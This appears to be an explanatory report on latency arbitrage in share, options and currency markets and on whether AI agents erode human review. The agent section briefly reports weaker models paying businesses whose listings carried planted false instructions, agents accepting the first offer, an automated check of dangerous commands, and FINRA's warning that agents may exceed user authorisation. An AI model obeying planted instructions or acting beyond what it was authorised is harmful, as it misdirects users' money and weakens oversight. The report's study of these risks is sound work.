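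1. On each of the 43 days, the authors compared the total profit from races with the value of shares traded in London. Profits were close to 0.42 basis points of trading every day, and differences in trading volume accounted for 81 percent of the variation in profits.
2. They applied that rate to all British share trading, which gave about £60 million a year.
3. They applied it to the trading that exchanges around the world reported for 2018. The result was $4.8 billion, which implies about $114 trillion of trading.

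A second version of the estimate, which also allowed for how much prices moved, gave $4.7 billion. The strictest and loosest rules for counting races gave $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the main estimates were $6.5 billion and $7.0 billion.

The third step, which applies the London rate to other markets, is the weak one. The close fit between profits and volume shows that the rate was steady in London for nine weeks in 2015, but not that it was the same in New York or Shenzhen. The United States had 16 share exchanges, so a price change on one could set off races on the other 15, and the true rate there may well be higher. Some exchanges included their opening and closing auctions in the reported volume, and there is much less to race for in an auction, so the estimate for those exchanges may be too high. The total also leaves out futures,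 currencies and government bonds, where closely linked prices offer many opportunities for races. The paper acknowledges these limits and presents the figure as a rough guide to the size of the problem. It calls for other researchers and regulators to repeat the work elsewhere, which is hard mainly because few regulators collect the failed messages.

More importantly, the $5 billion is the prize, and nobody has shown that firms spend that much to win it. Six firms win most of the races, so some of the money is probably profit, which uses up no resources. Laughlin and colleagues' earlier estimate that the Chicago–New Jersey links cost more than $500 million is closer to a measure of waste, but it covers one route and several years. The amount wasted each year worldwide could be far below $5 billion.

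### When it rained between Chicago and New York

The London study infers what would happen without the races. Bad weather provided something closer to an experiment, because rain and snow disrupt microwave links. In 2011 and 2012, only a small group of firms had access to microwave links between Chicago and New York. When heavy rain fell anywhere along the route, their systems switched automatically to fibre, and they lost their lead of about two milliseconds over everyone else.

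Shkilko and Sokolov compared rainfall, recorded every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations along the route, with trading in 100 of the most active exchange-traded funds, such as SPY. The effect was clearest in roughly the wettest tenth of the intervals, when the price impact of a trade (how far the price moved in the trade's direction over the next 15 seconds) fell by about 7 percent. Market makers were losing less to traders with fresher news. The effective spread and volatility also fell. In the version published in 2020, Shkilko and Sokolov again found reductions, with market makers losing up to 6.7 percent less and investors paying up to 5.2 percent less.

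Rain might affect trading in other ways, for example by putting traders in Chicago or New York in a bad mood. But the results held for rainfall in Ohio alone, which every microwave route crossed but where few financial firms had offices. Rain also had no effect on the cost of trading futures in Chicago. That fits the explanation, because news about the S&P 500 travelled almost entirely from the futures to the funds, so market makers in Chicago had little to fear from a fast link to New York.

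The advantage disappeared for good after one network operator began selling the latest prices to anyone who would pay a small subscription, in the winter of 2012–13, and others followed. Rain then no longer affected the cost of trading. Spreads were lower in the three months after the change than in the three months before it, and trading volume rose. Many other things can change in a few months, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rain, but it supports the same conclusion.

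An industry reply published by Markets Media argued that market quality had suffered only while a few firms had microwave links, and that wide adoption had restored it "rain or shine". This is a fair reading of the results, and it makes the study evidence against unequal speed more than against speed itself. But it doesn't justify the spending if wide adoption only restored the market quality investors had before the first tower went up, because they then got nothing for the cost of the towers. The study can't settle whether quality only returned to its earlier level, because its data begin in January 2011, at about the time the first network opened.

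Wide access to one fast link didn't end the competition either. The London data come from 2015, more than two years after the subscriptions began, and by then firms were beating each other by microseconds.

### The faster connection in Stockholm

*Trading Fast and Slow*, a study of Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange by Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, suggests the opposite. In September 2012, the exchange offered customers who already had computers in its data centre a faster connection for an extra fee. The researchers could see which firms bought it and how each of them traded.

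After the upgrade, the effective spread fell by 2 percent, which cut the cost of a 500,000-kronor trade from 420 kronor to 412. The size of trade the market could absorb before the price moved rose from about 761,000 kronor to 822,000. According to the published abstract, trading conditions improved even for firms with no computers in the data centre (Brogaard and colleagues 2015).

The firms that bought the upgrade were mainly market makers, and it helped them in two ways. They could withdraw or change offers before better-informed traders got to them, so they lost less. They could also manage their holdings more easily. A market maker that has bought too many shares normally offers the next seller a worse price to avoid being left with even more. The fastest firms in Stockholm kept quoting competitive prices on both sides even when their holdings were large. In the study, this second effect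 accounted for most of the improvement.

The two studies probably differ in large part because different kinds of firms bought the extra speed. Between Chicago and New York, the fastest firms mostly used it to trade against other people's quotes, while most buyers in Stockholm used it to keep better quotes. London in 2015 looks more like the American case, since most of its top six firms were mainly snipers. Successful cancellations in London's races saved the firms posting offers only about 0.01 basis points of trading, compared with an effective spread of more than 3. When their posted offers were taken in a race, the six fastest firms lost 1.70 basis points on average and the others lost 1.93, so speed gave little protection. Outside races, the fastest firms earned about twice as much as others from the offers they posted, which fits the Stockholm finding that speed also helps with ordinary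 market making.

The Stockholm study measures what investors gained but gives little information about what the upgrade cost the firms that bought it. Savings of eight kronor per half million traded could total more or less than those firms spent on fees and equipment. The next upgrade might also bring smaller gains, because once every market maker has the faster connection, a still faster one might do little to improve how they manage their inventory.

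### What computers had already achieved

High-frequency firms often defend themselves by pointing to how cheap trading has become. This is a good argument for automation, because a program can keep prices up to date in hundreds of shares at once for far less than a room full of dealers would cost. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic markets clearly made trading cheaper.

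They also note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The spending on the shortest delays therefore came after most of the benefit. The dates don't prove that automation caused the whole fall, because the switch to prices in cents would have narrowed American spreads anyway. But the microwave towers were built later, so it is hard to credit them with the fall.

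The second defence is that the cost per trade is tiny. It is small enough that, as Aquilina and colleagues say, ordinary households need not consider it when they save for retirement, but that doesn't make the spending useful. A cost of 53 cents on one purchase adds up to a large amount over trillions of dollars of trading, and a large investor will notice a possible saving of 17 percent.

A better defence, which is partly right, is that somebody has to keep prices in line with the news, and the profit from winning races pays for it. Without that profit, firms might watch Chicago less closely, and the price of SPY would lag behind the futures price for longer. Races do attract several watchers, since a race has losers only if more than one firm is watching. But a market maker has to follow the news anyway to avoid offering bad prices, and it earns the spread for doing so. Races also reward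 being first rather than being accurate, so most of the extra money goes on beating firms that already have the same news.

Investors would hardly notice if trading slowed by a few microseconds, but they would notice a delay of a few seconds while a person checked each order. Judging from the London figures, giving up the winner's lead would leave each price out of date for an extra 0.04 seconds a day. If every stale quote instead stood for two seconds while someone read an order, the same 537 races would leave the price out of date for about 18 minutes a day. An investor trading at a random moment would then have about a one in 28 chance of meeting an outdated price.

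## Market designs that make speed worth less

A lead of a few microseconds is valuable because exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Other rules could give traders time to cancel stale quotes, or let those quotes trade at an up-to-date price even if the traders were too slow to cancel them.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. During the interval, traders can change or withdraw their orders, and nobody else can see them. At the end, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price, and trades take place at the price where the two amounts meet. Unfilled orders carry over to the next auction. Orders that arrive in the same interval have equal priority, so if two of them compete for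 too few shares at the same price, the exchange divides the shares in proportion to the size of each order.

Suppose a share's value jumps from $20.00 to $20.05 just before an auction, and a market maker's old offer to sell 500 shares at $20.01 is still in the book. Two fast firms have seen the news, and firm A's order arrives a microsecond before firm B's:

| Order | Limit price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
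| Market maker sells | $20.01 | 500 |
| Pension fund sells | $20.06 | 200 |
| Firm A buys | $20.04 | 500 |
| Firm B buys | $20.05 | 500 |

The exchange then compares the totals:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $20.01 to $20.04 | 1,000 | 500 |
| $20.05 | 500 | 500 |
| $20.06 | 0 | 700 |

The two sides match at $20.05, and firm B buys all 500 shares. Firm A gets nothing even though it arrived first. On an ordinary exchange, A would have bought the shares at $20.01 and made $20 at the market maker's expense. Here the market maker receives what the shares are now worth. A and B can beat each other only by bidding more, which removes the profit from sniping.

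This protection requires at least two informed bidders. If B had not seen the news, any price from $20.01 to $20.04 would have matched A's 500 shares with the market maker's 500. The exchange would have needed a rule for choosing the price, and A would probably have kept some profit.

However, one firm will rarely see the news in time when its rivals don't. A speed advantage matters only if the news arrives so late in the interval that the faster firm can still act on it and the slower one can't. Budish gives the proportion:

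share of news for which speed matters = lead ÷ interval

A lead of one microsecond could decide every race on an ordinary exchange. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, it would matter for only one piece of news in 100,000. In the example market used earlier, where the value jumps 100 times an hour, that is about once in 1,000 hours of trading, or roughly every seven months.

Larger speed advantages would keep some of their value. The two-millisecond lead that microwave links once gave over fibre would matter for 2 percent of news. Firms might still pay for a better route from Chicago, but they would have little reason to buy a chip that saves a few nanoseconds.

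Investors would have to wait an average of 50 milliseconds for the next auction. Little else would change for them, because in most 100-millisecond periods most securities don't trade at all, and a small purchase would still execute at the lowest asking price. Budish also warns that the auctions could have unintended consequences, but notes that continuous trading has had many too.

Kuhle's proposal to let investors set execution times would prevent some quotes from going stale. In his example, an investor in Albany could choose a time 150 milliseconds ahead, and more than 99 percent of her paired orders would execute in New York and Chicago simultaneously. But this helps only when the investor's own order would have made the quotes stale. An announcement from the Federal Reserve could still make a market maker's quotes stale.

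### Speed bumps

A speed bump delays orders without grouping them. A speed bump that does nothing but delay every message equally does not reduce sniping, because the market maker's cancellation and the snipers' orders still arrive in the same sequence.

IEX, which the SEC approved as a share exchange in 2016, combines an equal delay with a computer that updates quotes on their owners' behalf. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeal court's opinion, describes the system. With an invented travel time of 200 microseconds, it works like this:

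1. A price changes on another exchange in New Jersey.
2. After 200 microseconds, the news reaches IEX's computer. A sniper's order reaches the entrance to IEX at the same moment.
3. The order has to pass through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. The news does not go through the coil.
4. IEX's software predicts that the price is about to move against the market maker, and cancels or reprices the stale quote.
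5. After 550 microseconds, the sniper's order leaves the coil and finds no stale quote to trade against.

The real travel times between the New Jersey data centres range from 185 to 341 microseconds.

IEX at first used this repricing only for hidden orders, which other traders can't see. Budish objected that such orders take their prices from other exchanges without helping to set them. In 2020 the SEC let IEX extend the repricing to displayed orders, and a court upheld that decision in 2022. IEX had shown that 24 percent of its trading took place in the roughly 1.6 seconds a day, or 0.007 percent of the trading day, when its software was predicting a price change.

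An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would trade against a standing offer. A market maker can therefore cancel its offer without delay, and its software doesn't have to predict anything. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed one in 2017, but the SEC did not approve it, and later refused a version from Cboe's EDGA exchange. Greenwich Associates' *A Case for Asymmetric Speed Bumps in U.S. Equities* (2018) attributes the Chicago outcome largely to the trade-through rule. The rule would have required other exchanges to respect the displayed price, even though whoever posted it could withdraw it while a buyer's order was delayed.

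Greenwich Associates, a consultancy, suggested that traders should be free to ignore such quotes. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the trade-through rule, which would let traders ignore any quote (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). This would remove much of the objection to asymmetric delays, but not the complaint that they favour one group of traders.

Evidence from speed bumps in use is encouraging but hard to interpret. After Canada's TSX Alpha exchange introduced an asymmetric bump, the national regulator's study, published in January 2018, found no increase in trading costs across the market. Orders on Alpha were more likely to be filled, and in larger sizes, at a slightly higher cost. But Alpha also set a minimum order size and had an unusual fee structure, so the effect of the delay couldn't be isolated. Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found that spreads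 narrowed when shares began trading on IEX as an exchange. This account of both studies relies on summaries by Greenwich Associates, a consultancy that was arguing for asymmetric bumps. Links in its article point to a folder for a client called XTX, which is also the name of a large electronic market maker.

### The fight over IEX's options market

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price before a certain date. Sniping is a bigger threat to market makers in options than in shares. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options on some 11,000 securities, so a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes at once when one share's price moves.

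In September 2025 the SEC allowed IEX to open an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. IEX's software monitors quotes on eleven other exchanges, and market makers can let it cancel or reprice their own quotes. Citadel Securities, a high-frequency firm that handles about 30 percent of US trading in share options, asked a court to overturn the approval.

Citadel's best argument was that IEX protects market makers in only one direction. IEX withdraws a stale quote when the price is moving against the market maker, but leaves it in place when the move would make the trade more profitable for the market maker. Brokers have to send orders to the exchange with the best displayed price, so Citadel argued that they would be forced to trade on these terms.

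The court rejected the petition on 29 May 2026. Rosenbaum reasoned that an order can't match with a quote until it has left the coil, so the market maker is not backing out of a deal. IEX applies a published formula and has no discretion over individual trades. The law forbids only unfair discrimination, and the SEC had reasonably expected other investors to benefit from better quotes.

The SEC had relied partly on comments from five options market makers. One said it spent at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses to snipers, and another said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. These firms stood to gain from the protection, but Citadel offered no evidence that sniping didn't happen in options trading.

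Citadel also wanted to know what share of orders, rather than what share of the day, the software would affect. IEX estimated that it would be active for less than 0.001 percent of the trading day on average, but up to 0.2 percent, or about 47 seconds, for some options. The SEC replied that snipers' orders cluster in those moments, so a system that worked well would affect many orders. That answer is fair, but it doesn't show how many ordinary investors would also miss a trade. The court was deciding only whether the SEC had been reasonable, not whether the design would work.

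IEX opened its options exchange on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options. OCC puts IEX's share exchange at slightly over 4 percent of all American share trading, or about 8.5 percent of trading on exchanges. After ten years, protection from sniping has attracted a modest amount of trading but has not drawn most trading away from faster exchanges.

### Taiwan's move in the other direction

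The best evidence on batch auctions comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which replaced them with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The exchange had held an auction every five seconds since 2014 and said it was the only major market to do so throughout the day, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) studied the 100 largest Taiwanese companies from November 2019 to July 2020 in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*. Taiwan switched to continuous trading while the pandemic was disrupting markets worldwide, so they compared Taiwanese shares with Korean ones because the two countries had responded to the pandemic similarly. They also repeated the comparison over several periods, some well away from March 2020.

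After the switch, people who posted offers lost more to better-informed traders, as the sniping model predicts. The rest of the trading cost, which covers market makers' other expenses and profits, fell by less than these losses rose, so trading became more expensive overall. Losses grew most in the busiest shares, where trading costs rose, while in the quietest shares the two changes cancelled out. Some measures of how well prices reflected information improved and others got worse.

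Trading volume rose, which Indriawan and colleagues think was probably because of latency arbitrage. Some of the extra trading may have been snipers buying from slow market makers, so the increase may not mean the market was healthier, as people often assume when volume rises.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) agrees that volume rose, but reports narrower spreads and more stable prices. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong instead of Korea, which could explain part of the disagreement. Citadel also profits from continuous trading. The academic study seems more convincing because it tested its result over several periods and separated losses to informed traders from other costs. But an auction has no ordinary spread, so the study had to estimate one from the best unfilled orders, and its cost comparison depends partly on that method. Five seconds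 is also 50 times the interval Budish proposed, so the result doesn't show how much investors would gain from auctions every tenth of a second.

### Last look

In currency trading, some checks on each order have survived because the rules leave time for them. Much of this trading happens outside any central exchange. Dealers send prices to clients, and a client who wants to trade sends back a request. Under an arrangement called last look, the dealer can hold the request for a fraction of a second before accepting or refusing it.

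A stale quote is much less dangerous when the dealer can refuse requests to trade on it, because the dealer doesn't have to cancel the quote before a sniper arrives. Before accepting a request, the dealer can also check the client's credit and make sure that several clients haven't accepted the same offer on different platforms. Dealers argue that these protections let them quote narrower spreads.

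Clients complain that the dealer can use the delay for its own benefit. Suppose a client asks to buy a million euros at $1.1000 each. If the price rises to $1.1002 during the hold, the dealer refuses, and the client pays $200 more elsewhere. If the price falls to $1.0998, the dealer accepts, and the client pays $200 more than it would at the new price. Under a fairer version, the dealer would refuse the trade after a large move in either direction.

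The dealer also learns what the client wants before deciding whether to trade. It could buy euros for itself during the hold, push up the price and then refuse the request. A longer hold makes the right to refuse more valuable, so a dealer may be tempted to wait longer than its checks require.

Last look and IEX's system both protect whoever posted the price, but IEX has to follow a published formula, while a dealer decides for itself. Neither restores human approval of each order. In electronic trading, a program makes the last-look decision, and it protects the dealer from the client's order, whereas a broker's representative could question whether the client should send the order at all.

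### Why exchanges keep the race going

If batch auctions would help investors, an exchange should be able to win customers by offering them. In a model of this competition by Budish, Lee and Shim, an exchange could win customers this way but might not want to offer the auctions.

American share exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side. They make much more by selling speed, including space for customers' computers and fast data feeds. Budish puts this income at more than $1 billion a year. Batch auctions would make most of these speed products worthless.

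Suppose two exchanges each earn $100 million a year from selling speed. If one switches to auctions, it attracts enough trading to earn $150 million in the first year. Its rival then copies it. Neither can sell speed any more, and competition drives their trading fees down to cost, so neither makes a profit. The first exchange has gained $50 million once and loses $100 million every year after that. Both exchanges can work this out without making any agreement, so in the model, one possible outcome is that every exchange keeps continuous trading.

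The study of Taiwan suggests another reason. Continuous trading increased volume, and exchanges earn fees on volume. In 2021 Cboe won permission to hold batch auctions on BYX, one of its smaller American share exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

The model also predicts that an exchange that started offering auctions would easily attract traders. Regulators might therefore only need to make it more profitable for an exchange to go first, although Budish thinks that requiring auctions would certainly work. IEX's small market share gives some reason to doubt that traders would move so readily, but it isn't a direct test because IEX offers a delay rather than auctions.

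An exchange could also sell priority openly. Arbitrum, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, does this through Timeboost. Traders bid for a short period during which the winner's transactions are processed a fraction of a second ahead of everyone else's. Stale quotes are as exposed as before, but the network receives some of the money that traders would have spent on faster connections, such as microwave towers that mostly duplicate existing ones, and can spend it on something useful.

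Bidding replaces only part of the race, since traders without priority can still race each other. It also may not spread the profits more widely. A firm that is consistently best at exploiting the lead can afford to outbid its rivals in every auction, so a few firms might dominate.

### The interval that human approval would need

An auction every 100 milliseconds would not bring back human approval, because a person takes more than twice that long just to press a button. In 2017 Nasdaq introduced a type of order that had to wait half a second before it could trade. That wait was about 1,400 times IEX's delay, but still slightly shorter than the time people need to choose between two buttons.

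The formula for batch auctions also gives a rough idea of how long the interval would have to be. A firm that holds its response for a check is too late for any news that arrives during the final part of the interval. The table compares a person who reads an order in two seconds with an automatic check that takes 500 microseconds, long enough to fetch a client's position from another exchange's data centre:

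| Time between auctions | News that comes too late for the automatic check | News that comes too late for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 0.5% | All |
| 1 second | 0.05% | All |
| 5 seconds | 0.01% | 40% |
| 1 minute | under 0.001% | 3.3% |
| 10 minutes | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

With an auction every minute, a market maker could afford to let a person approve its cancellations. About one price jump in 30 would catch it before it could cancel, and even then, rival bidders would usually push the price of its shares close to their new value. The economist Jagannathan finds that one-minute auctions also make price crashes significantly less severe, though he adds that frequent auctions have not caught on and that researchers may be missing something about real markets.

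A person would also need enough time to read every order. Suppose a market maker posts one order to buy and one to sell each of 30 stocks, and changes them all for every auction. If a reviewer takes two minutes to read the 60 orders, the firm would need 24 reviewers when auctions run every five seconds, but only one when they run every ten minutes, and that reviewer would have time to question anything odd.

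Related markets would have to slow down as well. If shares traded once a minute while futures traded continuously, investors who wanted to act immediately would use futures, and firms would keep racing there. Slower auctions would also remove only one reason for automating approval. Human reviewers would still cost money, so a firm that wasn't required to employ them would probably let a program use the extra time.

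Replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions could make trading safer. Budish argues that continuous trading encourages firms to make their programs faster but less reliable, much as some brokers once dropped risk checks that took 125 microseconds. With an auction every tenth of a second, a broker could add up a client's commitments across several exchanges before releasing an order. The client would miss an auction only when news arrived too late for the broker to finish the check, which would be the case for half a percent of news.

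## Do AI agents compete on speed, and does human review suffer?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, such as fixing a bug, ordering a meal or buying shares. A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, but competition on speed and the volume of work both make this harder. When the first response wins, anyone who waits for approval loses the business. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read. As with trading orders, hiring more reviewers helps with the volume but not with the race to respond first.

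There is much more evidence that human reviewers struggle to keep up with the volume of work than that AI agents compete on speed. Reviewers have fallen behind at a real company, whereas the main evidence of a race among agents comes from a simulation.

### A simulated market where the first offer usually wins

To see how AI agents would trade with each other, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft. They invented all the customers, businesses and prices. Each customer wanted a few dishes from a Mexican restaurant, or a few jobs done by a contractor, along with one or two extras such as outdoor seating. Every customer and every business had its own agent, and the larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase went like this:

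1. The customer's agent searched for businesses and received a list of names and descriptions.
2. It sent messages to some of them to ask about prices and extras.
3. The businesses' agents replied, and could make formal offers.
4. The customer's agent accepted an offer and paid, without asking a person.

The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and some smaller open models. Developers have since released stronger models.

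Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and his co-authors report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, but the advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1. When hiring contractors, that model chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5.

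In a separate test with three identical businesses, the stronger models chose each about equally often, wherever it appeared in the search results, so the agents weren't just picking the first one listed.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents rewarded speed over quality. Showing this directly would require a test with a later offer that was better than the first, and the paper doesn't describe one. If all three offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first. The paper measures the customer's benefit as the value of the meal minus its price, and sets the value at twice the average price. In a hypothetical case where meals cost $11 on average, a meal is worth $22, so a customer whose agent accepts the first offer at $12 gains $10. If a $9 offer was about to arrive, accepting the first offer cost the customer $3.

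Some indirect evidence suggests that haste hurt customers. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65 percent with Sonnet 4 and 44 percent with GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them. But the benefit fell by only 4 percent with GPT-4o, one of the models most inclined to take the first offer, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

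A business would still have good reason to reply quickly. On the GPT-4.1 figures, if 100 customers each receive three offers, the first business to reply to all of them gets 60 orders and the last gets about 13. At a profit of $3 an order, the first business earns about $140 more than the last. A restaurant whose owner spent thirty seconds approving each offer would usually come last if its rivals' agents replied within a few seconds. The owner could avoid the delay by approving a menu and a minimum price in advance. However, the experiment didn't include human approval, so it shows only why a business might want to remove it.

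Customers could also end this race themselves by having their agents wait a minute and then compare all the offers received. This would work much like a batch auction, so replying a second sooner would give little advantage.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people keep control of high-stakes purchases. They also found that some weaker models sent all their payments to businesses whose descriptions contained false instructions, although Sonnet 4.5 was almost never misled by them. A customer who had to confirm each payment would have a chance to notice that it was going to the wrong business.

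Few of the agents in use seem to be in markets like this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Nearly half were in software engineering, while finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. One group of agents was placing cryptocurrency trades with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. The sample covers only Anthropic's customers and ends in early 2026.

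### A company that wrote more code than its staff could read

Software engineering offers better evidence about volume. At many companies, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which lets colleagues read the change before it is added.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

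By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. There were also more developers, so the total number of changes had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review.

The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to the company's reviewing as a whole:

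| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People did more than twice as many reviews as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which don't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, which suggests that people had time for only so much careful reviewing.

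Reviewers don't seem to have been more careless with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, changes labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, attracted about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to completion. By the end, AI was writing about 90 percent of all changes, so human review most likely declined because there was too much to read. The company also contributed to the decline late in the study, when it began letting software review and approve some changes automatically.

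The decline in human review didn't require a race between companies. A code change that waits an hour for a reviewer is still useful afterward, even if a rival has finished a similar one in the meantime. But the company's target counted completed changes, so staff had a reason to keep them moving, and the count didn't show that people were reading less of the code.

The decline in review did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. These measures would miss a program that had become harder to maintain, or a fault nobody had noticed yet. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no spending limit on the tools, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less strain on reviewers.

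### Review in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. By the end of the study period, at least 17 percent of code changes showed signs of AI use. People continued to review about 80 percent of the changes without such signs, but the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

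That gap disappeared when the study weighted contributors equally, so a few people who submitted many changes probably accounted for it. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. At the start of 2024, when the study found no sign of AI use, about half of their work was reviewed, which was already a smaller share than for other people. The fall from about 50 percent to under 30 is therefore better evidence of the agents' effect than the gap between 30 and 80 percent.

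Another independent study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most changes made by a person working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Closed changes can include rejected ones, so not all of these necessarily went into use unread. The study also found that contributors who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain this difference. The contributors who owned little code may have been working on simpler tasks, and the study recommends investigating which tasks each group takes on.

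### How often users approve a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a programmer. It originally asked the user to approve each action by default, so it is a useful test of how people handle a long series of approval requests. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when people use it more.

According to the study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible,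 but an interruption may come after the agent has done something harmful.

People were also less involved in complex tasks. Some human involvement was visible in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex, though an AI model made these classifications. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

If an agent asks for permission every thirty seconds and each request takes two seconds to read, the user spends four minutes of every hour reading requests. With ten such agents running at once, the user spends 40 minutes of every hour.

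By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. People may find it easier to judge a plan than a single command, or they may disagree with plans more often.

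An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the request came early in the session, but only about 5 percent did when it came after 50 or more others. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked the same command in 937 cases (89 percent).

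If these testers had also reviewed every command the automated check let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had caught only six of those.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the automated check blocks safe ones, which would be a nuisance if it happened too often. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was less common with the automated check (2.4 percent) than with manual approval (6.3 percent). But users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work might explain some of the gap.

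Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the check uses, so they can't save money by skipping it.

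The reason Anthropic gives customers for not approving every command is mostly the volume of commands. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) says that approving each one becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Users do care about speed, and about 17 percent of their interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But nobody else takes the work while a user reads a permission request, so a user who reads carefully loses only time.

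### Rules for agents that trade or pay

FINRA added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report for 2026, released on 9 December 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* (2025). The section, FINRA's *GenAI*, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks to investors, firms and markets. FINRA also warns that agents may go beyond what the user authorised.

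The section does not require a person to confirm each trade. It says brokers "may wish to consider" where to put human oversight and how to track and restrict what agents do. FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses, so a broker that lets an agent trade still has to supervise it. The broker largely decides how much of that supervision happens before each trade. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) describes agents that execute trades "with varying levels of human oversight".

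Such agents don't appear to be brokers' main use of AI. FINRA found that the most common use was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

An agent's order would still have to pass the automatic checks that the Market Access Rule requires, because the rule covers orders from both people and programs. FINRA doesn't mention AI agents in its guidance on the rule, but some of its recommendations would suit them. For example, FINRA suggests that brokers monitor the combined effect of the small orders that make up a large one. This could catch an agent whose orders each look harmless but together move the price a lot.

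Approving an agent in advance may be harder than approving an ordinary trading program. Someone authorising a program can examine the rule it will follow, but FINRA describes agents as able to plan and act without predefined rules, and warns that their reasoning can be difficult to trace. A firm can still limit how much an agent may spend and which markets it may use, but it will find it harder to predict what the agent will do within those limits.

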